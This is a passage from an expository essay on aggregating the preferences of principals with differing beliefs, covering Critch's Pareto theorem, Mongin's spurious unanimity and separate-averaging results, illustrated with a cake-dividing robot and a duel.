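Fixed weights are not always wasteful. A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake follows a Pareto-optimal policy, since she can't do any better. But when the weights are fairly even, the robot splits the cake every time, although both owners would prefer the bet.

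The bet is also worthwhile only if Alice and Bob disagree enough. If Alice gives red a 60% chance and Bob gives it 40%, the colour-dependent policy is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, so both prefer to share, which is worth 20. Compared with sharing, each would gain the second half of the cake, worth 10, when right and lose the first half, worth 20, when wrong, so the bet is better only for someone who is more than two thirds sure.

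### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are two initial weights, w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and together equal to one, such that after every history the agent's next action maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂].

P₁(observations) is the probability principal 1 gave to everything the agent has observed so far, supposing it took the actions it did. E₁[U₁] is the utility principal 1 would now expect from the action and the rest of the policy. The terms for principal 2 are defined in the same way, using principal 2's beliefs and values. The proof uses little more than some geometry and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

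The agent can toss a coin before it does anything else, then follow one policy on heads and another on tails. Both principals accept the coin's odds, so each values this mixture at the average of the two policies' values, weighted by those odds. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph whose axes are its value to principal 1 and its value to principal 2. Varying the odds gives every point on the straight line between two policies, so the set of all points is convex. With finitely many actions and observations, the set is a polygon whose corners are policies that do not randomise.

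If a policy is Pareto optimal, no point of the polygon is better for both principals. Because the polygon is convex, a straight line through the policy's point separates the polygon from the points that would be better for both. This line cannot slope upward, so w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] is constant along it for some non-negative weights, and no policy has a higher sum than this one. Conversely, if a policy maximises the sum, no other policy can be better for both, because such a policy would have a higher sum.

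We can combine the two principals' problems into one by supposing that a coin is tossed before the agent starts and that the agent never sees the result. With probability w₁, the world works as principal 1 believes and principal 1's utility function is the correct one to maximise. With probability w₂, the same holds for principal 2. The expected utility of any policy in this combined problem is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], the sum from the previous step. So a policy is Pareto optimal for the two principals exactly when it is optimal for a single agent facing the combined problem.

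That single agent should update its probabilities on what it sees and choose whatever has the highest expected utility from then on. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the coin fell for principal 1 is proportional to w₁ times the probability that principal 1 gave to the observations. This is principal 1's effective weight. Multiplying each principal's expected utility by their effective weight gives the expression in the theorem, apart from a common factor that doesn't affect the choice.

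The agent's own actions do not affect the weights directly. Both principals know the policy, so they give the same probability to each action the agent might take in a given situation, and it cancels. Only their predictions about how the world will respond can change the weights.

A Pareto-optimal policy has to pass the test only after histories it can reach, because its behaviour after other histories affects nobody's expectations. A policy that passes after every history is optimal for the hidden-coin problem.

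The other detail is that when one weight is zero, maximising the weighted sum guarantees Pareto optimality only in the weak sense. Suppose there is also a biscuit, which Alice has no use for and Bob would like. If Bob's weight is zero, the robot can maximise the sum by giving Alice the cake and throwing the biscuit away. No policy is better for both of them, so this one is Pareto optimal in the weak sense, which Critch uses, as do Desai and colleagues. It is not Pareto optimal in the strong sense, because giving Bob the biscuit would help him without hurting Alice. Critch and Russell adopt the strong definition but allow zero weights, so their "if and only if" is slightly too strong. If both weights are positive, every policy that maximises the sum is Pareto optimal in the strong sense. The converse also holds because the attainable set is a polygon, so every policy that is Pareto optimal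 in the strong sense maximises the sum for some pair of positive weights.

### What stays fixed and what moves

The principals fix the initial weights when they choose the policy, and from that standpoint the agent always maximises the same weighted sum. If the agent recalculates its choice after an observation, it needs weights updated for that observation.

The cake makes this easy to check. With initial weights of 0.5, the value of a policy is half of Alice's expected utility plus half of Bob's. Sorting the terms by colour instead of by person gives

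0.5 × [0.9 × Alice's utility if red + 0.1 × Bob's utility if red] + 0.5 × [0.1 × Alice's utility if green + 0.9 × Bob's utility if green].

The robot can maximise each bracket separately. If it sees red, Alice's effective weight is 0.9 and she gets the cake. If it sees green, her effective weight is 0.1 and Bob gets it. A robot that kept both weights at 0.5 after looking at the cake would split it between them, which doesn't maximise the original sum.

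Different initial weights lead to different bets:

| Alice's initial weight | If red | If green | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Bob gets the cake | Bob gets the cake | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | They share | Bob gets the cake | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | Alice gets the cake | Bob gets the cake | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | Alice gets the cake | They share | 29 | 18 |
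| Above 0.95 | Alice gets the cake | Alice gets the cake | 30 | 0 |

The exact boundaries are 1/19, 2/11, 9/11 and 18/19, so the colour-dependent policy is right for a broad range of initial weights. If the probabilities are 60% and 40% and the initial weights are equal, seeing red shifts the effective weights to 0.6 and 0.4, which is not enough to change what the robot does.

Each principal's effective weight is proportional to their initial weight times the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose the initial weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent backs the project that principal 1 expects to succeed with probability 0.6 and principal 2 with probability 0.3. If the agent sees the project succeed, the weights for its next decision are in the ratio 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.89 and 0.11. If the project fails, they are about 0.70 and 0.30.

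The weights don't change until the agent observes something, so it uses the initial weights when it decides whether to back the project, however much its principals disagree. An observation that both principals thought equally likely doesn't change the weights either. Two people can agree on how likely every reading from the agent's instruments is and still disagree about the hidden facts behind those readings. The agent then keeps the same weights and continues to calculate each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs. If the principals have the same beliefs about everything, the weights never change and the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's.

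Each principal expects to gain from the shift. If their weights start equal, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that hers will rise to 0.9 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1, so she expects it to average 0.82. Bob expects the same for his own weight. Both are therefore happy to sign, although their expectations can't both be right.

Economists had met this pattern in models of financial markets. When investors start from different beliefs, an efficient division of consumption among them must depend on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to past events. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, derived a similar rule for a society that ranks policies. His axioms include a version of the Pareto principle and dynamic consistency, which means that the ranking of what can still happen must agree with the ranking made beforehand. Hayashi proves that if the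 ranking also ignores what people would have received in events that did not occur, it must be based on a weighted sum of expected utilities. Each person's weight is proportional to their initial weight times the probability they gave to the event that did occur.

In a variant of the result for a society that cares about equality, a person's weight also falls if they stood to do well in the events that did not occur. If the cake turned out to be red, Bob would lose influence because he had expected so much from a green one.

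Hayashi defends this dependence on the past with a story by the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. One child, Benjamin, loses the toss and asks for another, because she still prefers a toss to giving the treat to his sister. She answers that he had his chance. Bob is in much the same position if he asks for half of a red cake. The robot agreed to treat him generously in a case that did not arise, and Alice accepted the risk of that case in return.

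### How the view escapes the impossibility

Mongin's theorem concerns agents with one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome. The agent in Critch's theorem is different because the utility it assigns to an outcome can depend on the state of the world. In the hidden-coin problem, it still has a single set of probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Software that solves ordinary POMDPs can compute its policy.

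To see this, let p₁(s) and p₂(s) be the principals' probabilities for a state s, and u₁(x) and u₂(x) their utilities for an outcome x. The agent values getting x in state s at w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + w₂p₂(s)u₂(x). Let p₀(s) = w₁p₁(s) + w₂p₂(s), the weighted average of the two probabilities. The same value is then

p₀(s) × [λ₁(s)u₁(x) + λ₂(s)u₂(x)], where λᵢ(s) = wᵢpᵢ(s)/p₀(s).

The factor in front is a probability, and the bracket is a utility that depends on the state. With equal initial weights, the robot's choices match those of an agent that gives red a probability of 0.5 and whose utility is 0.9 of Alice's plus 0.1 of Bob's after red, and 0.1 of Alice's plus 0.9 of Bob's after green. Under that utility function, giving Alice a whole red cake is worth 27, sharing it is worth 20 and giving it all to Bob is worth 3.

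Billot and Qu's example works the same way. Both principals prefer an act that yields x if E happens and y otherwise, although x and y each have a total utility of −4 and so score −2 at equal weights. But the act yields x only if E happens, and by then the weights have shifted to 0.85 and 0.15, which give x a score of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. Outcome y has the same score if E does not happen. So the agent takes the act and never regards the result as worse than the safe option. Someone who keeps equal weights will think the result bad in either case.

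Mongin had examined this escape two decades earlier, in *The paradox of the Bayesian experts and state-dependent utility theory* (1998). Insurance economists use utilities that depend on the state because a sum of money may be worth less to someone in the states where that person is dead. Mongin first lets everyone's utilities depend on the state without any restriction. An agent can then add up its principals' valuations with positive weights and satisfy every form of the Pareto principle, including strong Pareto, whatever the principals prefer. He also proves that any solution must be such a weighted sum.

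But he calls the result unimpressive, because "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". If utilities can vary freely with the state, a person's choices no longer reveal their probabilities, since doubling the probability of a state and halving every utility in it leaves their choices the same.

If we write Bob's utilities on a scale ten times as large, a whole cake is worth 300 to him, and the initial weights must become 10/11 for Alice and 1/11 for Bob to keep the robot's policy the same. The average probability of red then rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Since only the units of Bob's utility have changed, it is hard to call this average a belief about the cake.

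Mongin then asks what happens if the probabilities must represent people's actual beliefs. He borrows a method from Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, who proposed asking people how they would choose if their probabilities were some stated set of numbers. The answers reveal a person's utilities in each state, and comparing them with the person's actual choices then reveals their actual probabilities. When Mongin applies the Pareto principle to both the actual and the hypothetical choices, the result is again dictatorial. If the principals' utilities are affinely independent in every state of some set, the agent's relative probabilities across that set must be those of one principal.

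The cake case shows why. If Alice and Bob each gave red a probability of 0.5, they would expect 15 each from the colour-dependent policy and 20 each from sharing, so both would choose to share. If the robot kept its utilities and changed only its probabilities, it would still value the colour-dependent policy at 27 and would overrule them both. In practice, the robot would get new weights when its principals' beliefs changed. Its utilities therefore depend on its principals' beliefs as well as their values.

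Mongin thinks this restores the original paradox only in part, because affine independence is a strong assumption to make in every state. In his example, two holidaymakers have quite different tastes in outdoor sports when the weather is good but are indifferent among them all when it is bad. The conclusion therefore applies only to states where people's tastes differ enough, and he constructs a three-person case in which nobody is a dictator of either kind. Still, he does not accept state-dependent utility as the way out, and looks instead to the ex post Pareto principle, with many reservations.

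Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, argue that Savage's third and fourth axioms are each incompatible with strong Pareto on their own. The third requires someone who prefers one outcome to another to prefer it whatever event has occurred. The robot violates this because it would rather give the cake to Alice than to Bob after red, and the reverse after green. The fourth requires that the prize not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. The robot violates this too. If losing the bet means nobody gets any cake, it would rather bet on red when the prize is a cake for Alice and on green when the prize is a cake for Bob, so we can't tell from its bets which colour it thinks more likely.

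How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. A robot that divides cakes by a prior agreement doesn't need an opinion about their colour, but it would be a poor choice for someone who wants it to predict the colour.

### A bet, or a discovery about values

Critch finds it counterintuitive that a principal who predicts well should gain influence over the agent's goals. It would be less surprising if the agent only came to rely on that principal's beliefs. It is not obvious why Alice's wishes should count for more because she predicted a colour correctly.

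Critch's first answer is that the policy settles bets between the principals. If Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, she can ask for more weight if they appear and offer him more if they don't. With equal initial weights, the theorem sets her weight at about 0.82 if they appear and 0.11 if they don't. Both expect to benefit. A policy that leaves out a bet both would accept is not Pareto optimal, so the principals have to agree to the shifts or pass up something they both want.

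Critch and Russell point out that such bets make otherwise irrelevant facts relevant. Two people may have no practical interest in whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, but if they have bet $100 on it, the person holding the money needs to find out. Critch and Russell expect that when the parties to a contract have different beliefs and aim for Pareto optimality, its terms will tend to contain bets, whether or not anyone describes them that way. They suggest that making the bets explicit could help negotiators write contracts that both sides find more attractive, provided both sides are still willing to honour them after the bets are decided.

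The second reading treats the hidden coin as real, so the agent is unsure which utility function is correct and its observations are evidence on the question. After seeing a red cake, it is 90% confident that Alice's values are correct. Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural, since the coin is a fiction that ties facts to values, and many people would call mixing the two a category mistake. But many people also feel that moral questions have right answers and that experience of the world can help to find them. Critch suggests that someone who was in effect acting for several combinations of beliefs and values would shift toward one set of values as evidence came in, and that this might feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question.

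This is an interesting guess about human psychology, but Critch offers no evidence for it. It is a weak account of what the agent has learned. The colour of a cake has no bearing on who should have it, and the 90% depends on units just as the robot's belief about the colour does. With Bob's utilities on the larger scale, the same robot following the same policy would be 99% confident in Alice's values. The betting interpretation avoids this problem because it refers only to what each principal gets in each case, which does not depend on anyone's units.

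### Where the weights start

The theorem leaves the initial weights open, as Harsanyi's did. Critch notes that maximising principal 1's utility and ignoring principal 2 is Pareto optimal, but that two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. The model also leaves out what each side could get on its own and the temptation to misreport beliefs and values, both of which a bargain has to take into account.

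A pair of weights does not always determine the policy. Suppose Alice paid more for the robot, and she and Bob agree that she should expect 28. In the table, her expectation jumps from 27 to 29 when her initial weight passes 9/11. At exactly 9/11 the two policies score equally, and the theorem does not determine how to mix them. To give her 28, she and Bob have to specify a fair coin toss between the two, which gives him 22.5. Critch suggests changing the utilities very slightly so that the boundary of the attainable set becomes curved and each point on it has its own weights.

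*Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont, 2018) offers a rule that picks a policy without comparing people's utility scales. The rule sets the utility of each person's worst outcome to zero and ranks policies by the product of the expected utilities, each raised to an exponent that may depend on people's beliefs but not on their tastes. With equal exponents, the colour-dependent policy scores 27 × 27 = 729 and sharing scores 400. Scaling up Bob's utilities multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. The rule satisfies weak Pareto. Because the principals can also choose randomised policies, the policy with the highest product also maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities, so Critch's theorem applies to it.

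A more familiar alternative, relative utilitarianism, sets the utility of each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, then adds up everyone's utilities. Sprumont objects that the best outcome is often hard to identify. Suppose two patients have different diseases, and doctors may develop a good or an excellent treatment for each. If a good treatment has a utility of 0.5 and an excellent one 1, relative utilitarianism is indifferent between a good treatment for the first disease and one for the second. If an excellent treatment for the second disease then proves impossible, a good treatment becomes the second patient's best outcome, its utility rises to 1, and the second disease takes priority. The product rule requires identifying only the worst outcome, so its ranking does not change.

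Sprumont also defends respecting every agreement with an argument from the economist Darrell Duffie. In Savage's theory, a probability is a weight that explains someone's choices, and it may reflect things other than how likely they think an event is. Savage and Robert Aumann discussed a man whose wife is gravely ill. He may think she will very likely die but still give that event little weight in his choices, because he would enjoy little without her. Such a weight cannot be mistaken, so an agent has no grounds for correcting it.

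This also changes what the theorem means, because the weights follow accuracy only when the principals' probabilities express what they actually think will happen. The proof uses each principal's probabilities only in combination with their utilities, and it still works if the probabilities are not really beliefs. If the man's wife dies, the agent will reduce his weight, although he predicted her death as well as anyone could. He still gets what he wanted, since he preferred to have his benefits if she lived, but the change in weight does not reward accurate prediction.

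A person's probabilities very often measure something besides likelihood, and Sprumont accepts that the Pareto principle is then open to objection. Before anyone weakens the principle, he would like a theory that can separate the part of those probabilities that measures likelihood from the rest.

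## Second view: set aside agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

The second way out keeps the agent an ordinary expected-utility maximiser but does not require it to respect every agreement among its principals. If two people want the same act only because they hold contradictory beliefs about its effects, the agent may disregard their agreement. Mongin made the general case for this view in a 1997 paper on spurious unanimity, which a journal published nearly two decades later.

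### Why agreement needs shared reasons

Mongin starts from the claim that an agent should have reasons for ranking one option above another, and that a preference is not itself such a reason. For example, the fact that someone would rather read than exercise does not show that anybody should spend more on libraries. He also assumes that the agent has no values or opinions of its own, so it must draw on its principals' reasons.

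When the principals prefer an act for the same reasons, the agent can adopt those reasons, but when their reasons conflict, it cannot adopt them all, and the premises don't determine which to choose. Their agreement, which Mongin calls spurious, then doesn't oblige the agent to prefer the act or to reject it. The principals may all be perfectly rational, because the conflict is between one person's reasons and another's.

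Mongin's example is a bridge between two countries. L is poor but peaceful, with old crafts and gentle farming. Its neighbour T has grown rich quickly, damaging its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for the bridge once the people of L agree. One group in L expects goods and people from T to sweep away a way of life it considers backward. The other group loves that way of life, but thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen and expects the bridge only to make life a little easier for the poor. Both groups therefore want the bridge, but he argues that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it. If T's businessmen do come, the second group will have helped bring about what it most wanted to avoid.

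People can agree on procedures in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of the voters are on their side. Both camps would back a two-thirds rule for the vote, because each expects to win.

A defender of the first view would probably reject the premise that preferences are not reasons. For an agent whose job is to carry out instructions, a joint instruction seems to be reason enough to act. Mongin is considering an agent that judges which option is better, and he treats the authority of collective decisions as a separate question.

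### How often it happens

For people who maximise expected utility, the reasons behind a preference are their probabilities and their utilities. Mongin uses this to construct spurious agreements at will. Take two outcomes, c and c′, such that principal 1 prefers c and principal 2 prefers c′. Take an event E that principal 1 considers more likely than not and principal 2 considers less likely than not. Act *a* yields c if E happens and c′ otherwise, and act *b* does the reverse. Principal i's gain from *a* over *b* is

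[pᵢ(E) − pᵢ(not-E)] × [uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′)].

Both factors are positive for principal 1 and negative for principal 2, so the product is positive for both. They agree on *a* although they disagree about everything that could justify it.

The construction works for any disagreement about the probability of E, even if both principals are on the same side of 50%. Suppose they give E probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and both consider a certain spinner fair and unrelated to E. Let F be the event that E happens and the spinner stops in the first 62.5% of its dial. Principal 1 gives F a probability of about 0.56 and principal 2 gives it about 0.44, so F can take the place of E in the construction. In Savage's theory the spinner is unnecessary, because people can already divide events as finely as they like. Two principals who differ at all in their probabilities, and who rank even one pair of outcomes in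 opposite ways, therefore have infinitely many spurious agreements. It is less clear how many of these concern choices that an agent will actually face, since few real options depend on a spinner.

Mongin suspected the same thing would happen in theories other than expected utility. Kurata and Nakamura consider Ann and Bob's reform an example, because the two politicians withhold judgment for opposite reasons.

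The argument also explains the impossibility theorem, whose proof has to apply the Pareto principle to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one. Mongin therefore considered a restricted principle, under which agreement binds the agent only if the principals rank both the relevant probabilities and the relevant outcomes alike. He found that non-dictatorial agents can satisfy it, but he did not endorse it, because people with different private information can agree about a probability and all be wrong.

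### Agreement without uncertainty

Mongin thinks agreement can be spurious even when everyone knows what will happen. In a second version of the bridge story, the bridge is certain to end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want the first effect but dislike the second, because they expect the poor to demand more say in politics once they are better off. The sentimentalists want the second and regret the first. Each group thinks its gain outweighs its loss, so both support the bridge. Mongin holds that the agent should not simply go along with them, because it would have to decide whether the two effects are good or bad, and the Pareto principle cannot settle that.

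This seems to rule out too much. If agreement counted only when people had the same reasons for it, very few agreements would count. A baker would like the customer's money without giving up the bread, and the customer would like the bread without paying, but we still give weight to their agreement to trade. Political compromises often work the same way. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, recalls a case from Isaac Levi in which a communist and a Catholic, whose aims differ, both prefer public health insurance with a ban on abortion to no public insurance.

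The two bridges also differ in a way that Mongin's argument leaves out. One outcome can partly satisfy two people with opposed wishes, but it can't make two contradictory predictions true. Suppose a cynic assigns utility 3 to the end of the old way of life and −1 to the comfort of the poor, while a sentimentalist assigns −1 and 3. The bridge then has utility 2 for each of them, so an agent that adds up their utilities approves it with any positive weights, without having to decide whether the old way of life deserves to survive.

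The first view's agent, which uses each person's own beliefs, also approves every unanimous choice. If two men are about to fight and each is 85% sure of winning, this agent counts 1.7 expected victories, though only one man can win. This is a reason to treat contradictory beliefs differently from opposed tastes, as most of the literature after Mongin has done.

### The duel and the panel of experts

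The duel example comes from Gilboa and colleagues. Two gentlemen have agreed to a duel, and either can still back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.10 and he prefers it to backing down. However, the equally weighted sum of the two men's utilities is −4 whoever wins. These numbers are the same as in Billot and Qu's clash between x, y and z.

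A man must be more than five sixths sure of winning to want the duel, so no single estimate of the odds could lead both men to fight. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement is no argument for the duel, not that anyone should stop it. An agent that averages the two men's beliefs goes further and rejects the duel. It gives each man a 50% chance of winning, which makes the duel worth −2 to each, however it weights their utilities.

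Howard Raiffa had described a similar conflict in 1968, in the textbook *Decision Analysis*. A decision maker consults a panel of experts about how likely various scenarios are and how good the outcomes would be. The experts may all prefer one option even though their average probabilities and average utilities favour another. Metschl gives a version with two experts, two options and two states:

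| | Probability of state 1 | x in state 1 | x in state 2 | y in state 1 | y in state 2 | Expected utility of x | Expected utility of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Second expert | 0.7 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Averages | 0.45 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Both experts choose y because each prefers it in the state they think likely, which is state 2 for the first expert and state 1 for the second. But each thinks x is much better in the other state. The experts' average utility is higher for x in both states, so on the averages the decision maker should choose x whatever the probabilities are. Raiffa thought it was right to follow the averages.

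Metschl doubts that the duel and the panel are parallel, since society can form its own opinion of duelling while Raiffa's decision maker has only the experts' opinions. For an agent with principals, it matters more that the gentlemen are choosing what happens to themselves, while the experts are only advisers and lose nothing when they are overruled. So Raiffa's example supports averaging for someone who wants good advice, but it is weaker support for overruling people about their own affairs.

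### A Pareto condition for agreed odds

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only where the principals' beliefs agree. They call an act a lottery if all the principals agree on the probability of each of its possible results. Their restricted Pareto condition requires that if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, the agent is indifferent too. The duel is not a lottery, because the two men disagree about the odds. A trade with no uncertainty between a baker and a customer is a lottery, however much their tastes differ. Mongin's restricted principle also requires the principals to rank the outcomes alike.

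Suppose that the agent and all its principals maximise expected utility, and that all of them can divide events as finely as they like. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the restricted condition holds if and only if the agent's probabilities and utilities have the form

p₀(E) = v₁p₁(E) + … + vₙpₙ(E) for every event E, and u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the coefficients v₁ to vₙ sum to one. The result for utilities is what Harsanyi's theorem would lead one to expect, since everyone uses the same odds for a lottery. The result for probabilities is more surprising. The condition applies only to acts with agreed odds, and yet it fixes the form of the agent's beliefs about events whose odds are in dispute.

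The proof starts with an event that every principal gives a probability of one half, and two outcomes, x and y, where the agent prefers x to y. One act yields x if the event happens and y otherwise, and another does the reverse. Both acts are lotteries, and every principal is indifferent between them. The agent must therefore be indifferent too, which is possible only if it also gives the event a probability of one half.

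Next, suppose that principal 1 gives a probability of 0.9 to each of two events, A and B, and principal 2 gives 0.3 to each. The agent cannot then give A 0.5 and B 0.7. To see why, imagine a coin that everyone, including the agent, considers fair and unrelated to A and B. Let H be the event that either the coin lands heads and A happens, or it lands tails and B does not happen. Principal 1 gives H a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and principal 2 gives it 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The agent would give it 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, which the first step rules out. So if each principal considers two events equally likely, the agent must too, which means that the probability it gives an event can depend only on the probabilities the principals give that event.

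A coin with different odds can mix two events in any other proportion, and the agent's probability for the mixture is its probabilities for the two events, averaged in that proportion. The agent's probability is therefore a linear function of the principals' probabilities. Everyone assigns probability zero to an impossible event, so the function has no constant term, and everyone assigns probability one to a certain event, so the coefficients sum to one.

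The actual proof uses a theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov instead of coins. If all the principals can divide events without limit, the theorem implies that the combinations of probabilities they give to events form a convex set. It also guarantees that, for every probability from 0 to 1, there is an event to which they all give that probability. Every list of outcomes and odds in Harsanyi's framework therefore corresponds to some act whose odds all the principals accept, and Harsanyi's theorem then gives the result for utilities.

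*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) reuses the step about probabilities of one half to derive a combination of beliefs from a different condition, restricted sovereignty. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the agent meets conditions of this kind only approximately, its utilities and probabilities are still approximately linear combinations of those of its principals.

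Gilboa and colleagues had a political reason to welcome their theorem. If it were impossible to combine everyone's preferences, a party that narrowly won an election could claim it had no choice but to ignore the minority. Their theorem removes that excuse, because the impossibility depends on a condition they find counterintuitive.

### What the condition permits and what it gives up

The theorem does not require the coefficients to be positive. In the duel, an agent that gives each man's utility a weight of −1/4 values the duel at −1/4 × (−4) = 1 whoever wins. This agent always wants the men to fight, and it satisfies the restricted condition. An agent that copies the first man's beliefs and utilities, making him a dictator, also satisfies the condition and approves the duel. The theorem alone therefore doesn't settle the case that motivated it. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative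 Utilitarianism*, notes that the part about utilities can be trivially true, because when there are at least as many people as outcomes, nearly every utility function is a linear combination of theirs.

Stronger conditions exclude these agents. Strong Pareto, applied to lotteries, makes every utility weight positive, as in Harsanyi's setting. We can rule out negative coefficients for beliefs by requiring the agent to consider one event more likely than another whenever all its principals do, but this principle fails when people have private information. Gilboa and colleagues leave these additions to the reader. "Separate averaging" usually means their theorem together with positive coefficients.

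With equal coefficients, the robot with the cake gives red a probability of 0.5. It scores sharing at 20 and the colour-dependent policy at 15, so it shares the cake. Alice and Bob both prefer the colour-dependent policy, but they disagree about the probability of red, so the robot does not have to follow their shared preference.

An averaging agent respects more agreements than the condition requires. Suppose two principals both want a project, and each would still want it after adopting the other's beliefs. They disagree about the odds, so the restricted condition doesn't apply. But both would also want the project at any probability between their own. An agent with positive coefficients uses such a probability, so it approves the project.

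The agent does overrule principal 1 about their own savings, even if the venture would also give principal 2 a small guaranteed benefit. This agreement is hard to call spurious. Principal 1 wants the venture because E seems likely, and principal 2 wants it for the guaranteed benefit, so their reasons do not contradict each other as the two gentlemen's do. The restricted condition still sets the agreement aside, only because the principals give E different probabilities. Metschl makes the related complaint that the condition avoids the impossibility by ignoring every agreement that involves disputed probabilities, and so leaves open when an agent should respect such an agreement. The principals may also insist on their joint choice even after they understand that it comes from quite different beliefs.

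### Later versions

Later work narrows down the coefficients. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, limit unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. Their condition holds exactly when society averages utilities and beliefs separately, with no negative coefficients in either average. In their work on deliberation, Billot and Qu apply the Pareto principle to people who have settled their disagreement about either utilities or beliefs. If everyone prefers one act to another using the consensus utilities and their own beliefs, society must prefer it too, and the same holds when they use the consensus beliefs and their own utilities. A group's deliberation satisfies this only if the consensus utilities and beliefs are weighted averages of the members' initial ones.

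Brandl fixes the weights completely. The 2004 theorem considers one set of preferences at a time, so it allows the coefficients to change arbitrarily whenever somebody's preferences do. Brandl looks for a single rule that covers every possible set of preferences, and adds a condition that connects them. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two acts while one principal has no preferences. If this principal then comes to prefer one of the acts, so should the agent, provided that the principal's odds for the results of both acts match the agent's. For groups of at least three, this condition and several others, including equal treatment of all principals, leave only one rule. The agent gives everyone's beliefs equal weight and adds up utilities as relative utilitarianism does, so Sprumont's objection about identifying each person's best outcome applies too.

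Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, changes how the agent combines beliefs, because ordinary averages do not fit well with Bayes' rule. In his version of the duel, the second man is obsessed with honour and doesn't mind dying, so losing is worth 0 to him. The two men also consider three possibilities instead of two:

| | First man is stronger (he wins) | Second man is stronger (he wins) | Second man has a better weapon (he wins) |
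|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Everyone then learns that there is no better weapon. If the agent updates its average by Bayes' rule, it gives the first man a 0.50/0.60 = 83% chance of winning and, averaging the men's utilities equally, values the duel at 0.08. If each man updates his own beliefs first and the agent averages the results, it gives the first man only a 72% chance and values the duel at −0.19. So the agent must either depart from the average of the men's updated beliefs or abandon the plan it would have made in advance. The figures differ because the first man had given the news a probability of 0.9 and the second man 0.3. Updating the average by Bayes' rule therefore gives the first man's beliefs three times the weight of the second man's, much as the effective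 weights shift under the first view, while averaging the updated beliefs weights them equally.

Dietrich multiplies the principals' probabilities instead of adding them. The agent raises each principal's probabilities to a fixed power, with the powers summing to one, then multiplies the results for each state and rescales the products to sum to one. The agent gets the same result whether it combines beliefs before or after the news, and in the example it values the duel at 0.01 either way. It still combines utilities by weighted addition. If there are more than two states, no other kind of rule is consistent with Bayes' rule, changes smoothly with the principals' preferences and satisfies a very weak Pareto condition.

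That condition binds the agent only when its principals have the same beliefs about everything. Dietrich weakens it this far because people may agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. For example, everyone may believe that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, while others think the advisers predicted no harm and were wrong. The restricted condition of 2004 counts this as agreement about the probability.

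Multiplying also has a drawback, because its result can depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. In the duel, the rule gives the first man a 50.4% chance of winning. If we merge the second man's two ways of winning into one, the first man's chance falls to exactly 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Ordinary averages don't have this problem. Dietrich accepts this but replies that real people's beliefs also shift when someone describes the possibilities more finely, so averaging would not make the agent's beliefs stable in practice.

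Separate averaging also has a counterpart for principals who consider several probabilities plausible. Suppose Ann and Bob now both gain 30 from a reform in the first state and lose 70 in the second, so the reform is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann considers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and Bob considers those from 0.2 to 0.3 plausible. Neither can affirm that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. An agent that shared their tastes but used only Ann's 0.8 would affirm it. Kurata and Nakamura require the agent to respect such doubts when all the principals have them and their tastes do not conflict. They prove that, whichever plausible distribution we pick from each principal, the agent must then consider some weighted average of the picked distributions plausible.

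All these rules draw the agent's beliefs from its principals. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to settling beliefs and values with the same theorem, because values are an ethical question while beliefs depend on evidence, and a good method for one need not suit the other. They apply the Pareto principle only to bets on events that people with very different beliefs consider almost equally likely. For example, two people may disagree widely about a quantity and still give almost the same probability to its tenth decimal digit being even. This restricted principle is enough to make the agent's utility a weighted sum of its principals' utilities, but it doesn't restrict the agent's probabilities, which can come from its principals, from experts or from its own study of the evidence.

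## Third view: judge outcomes with one set of probabilities

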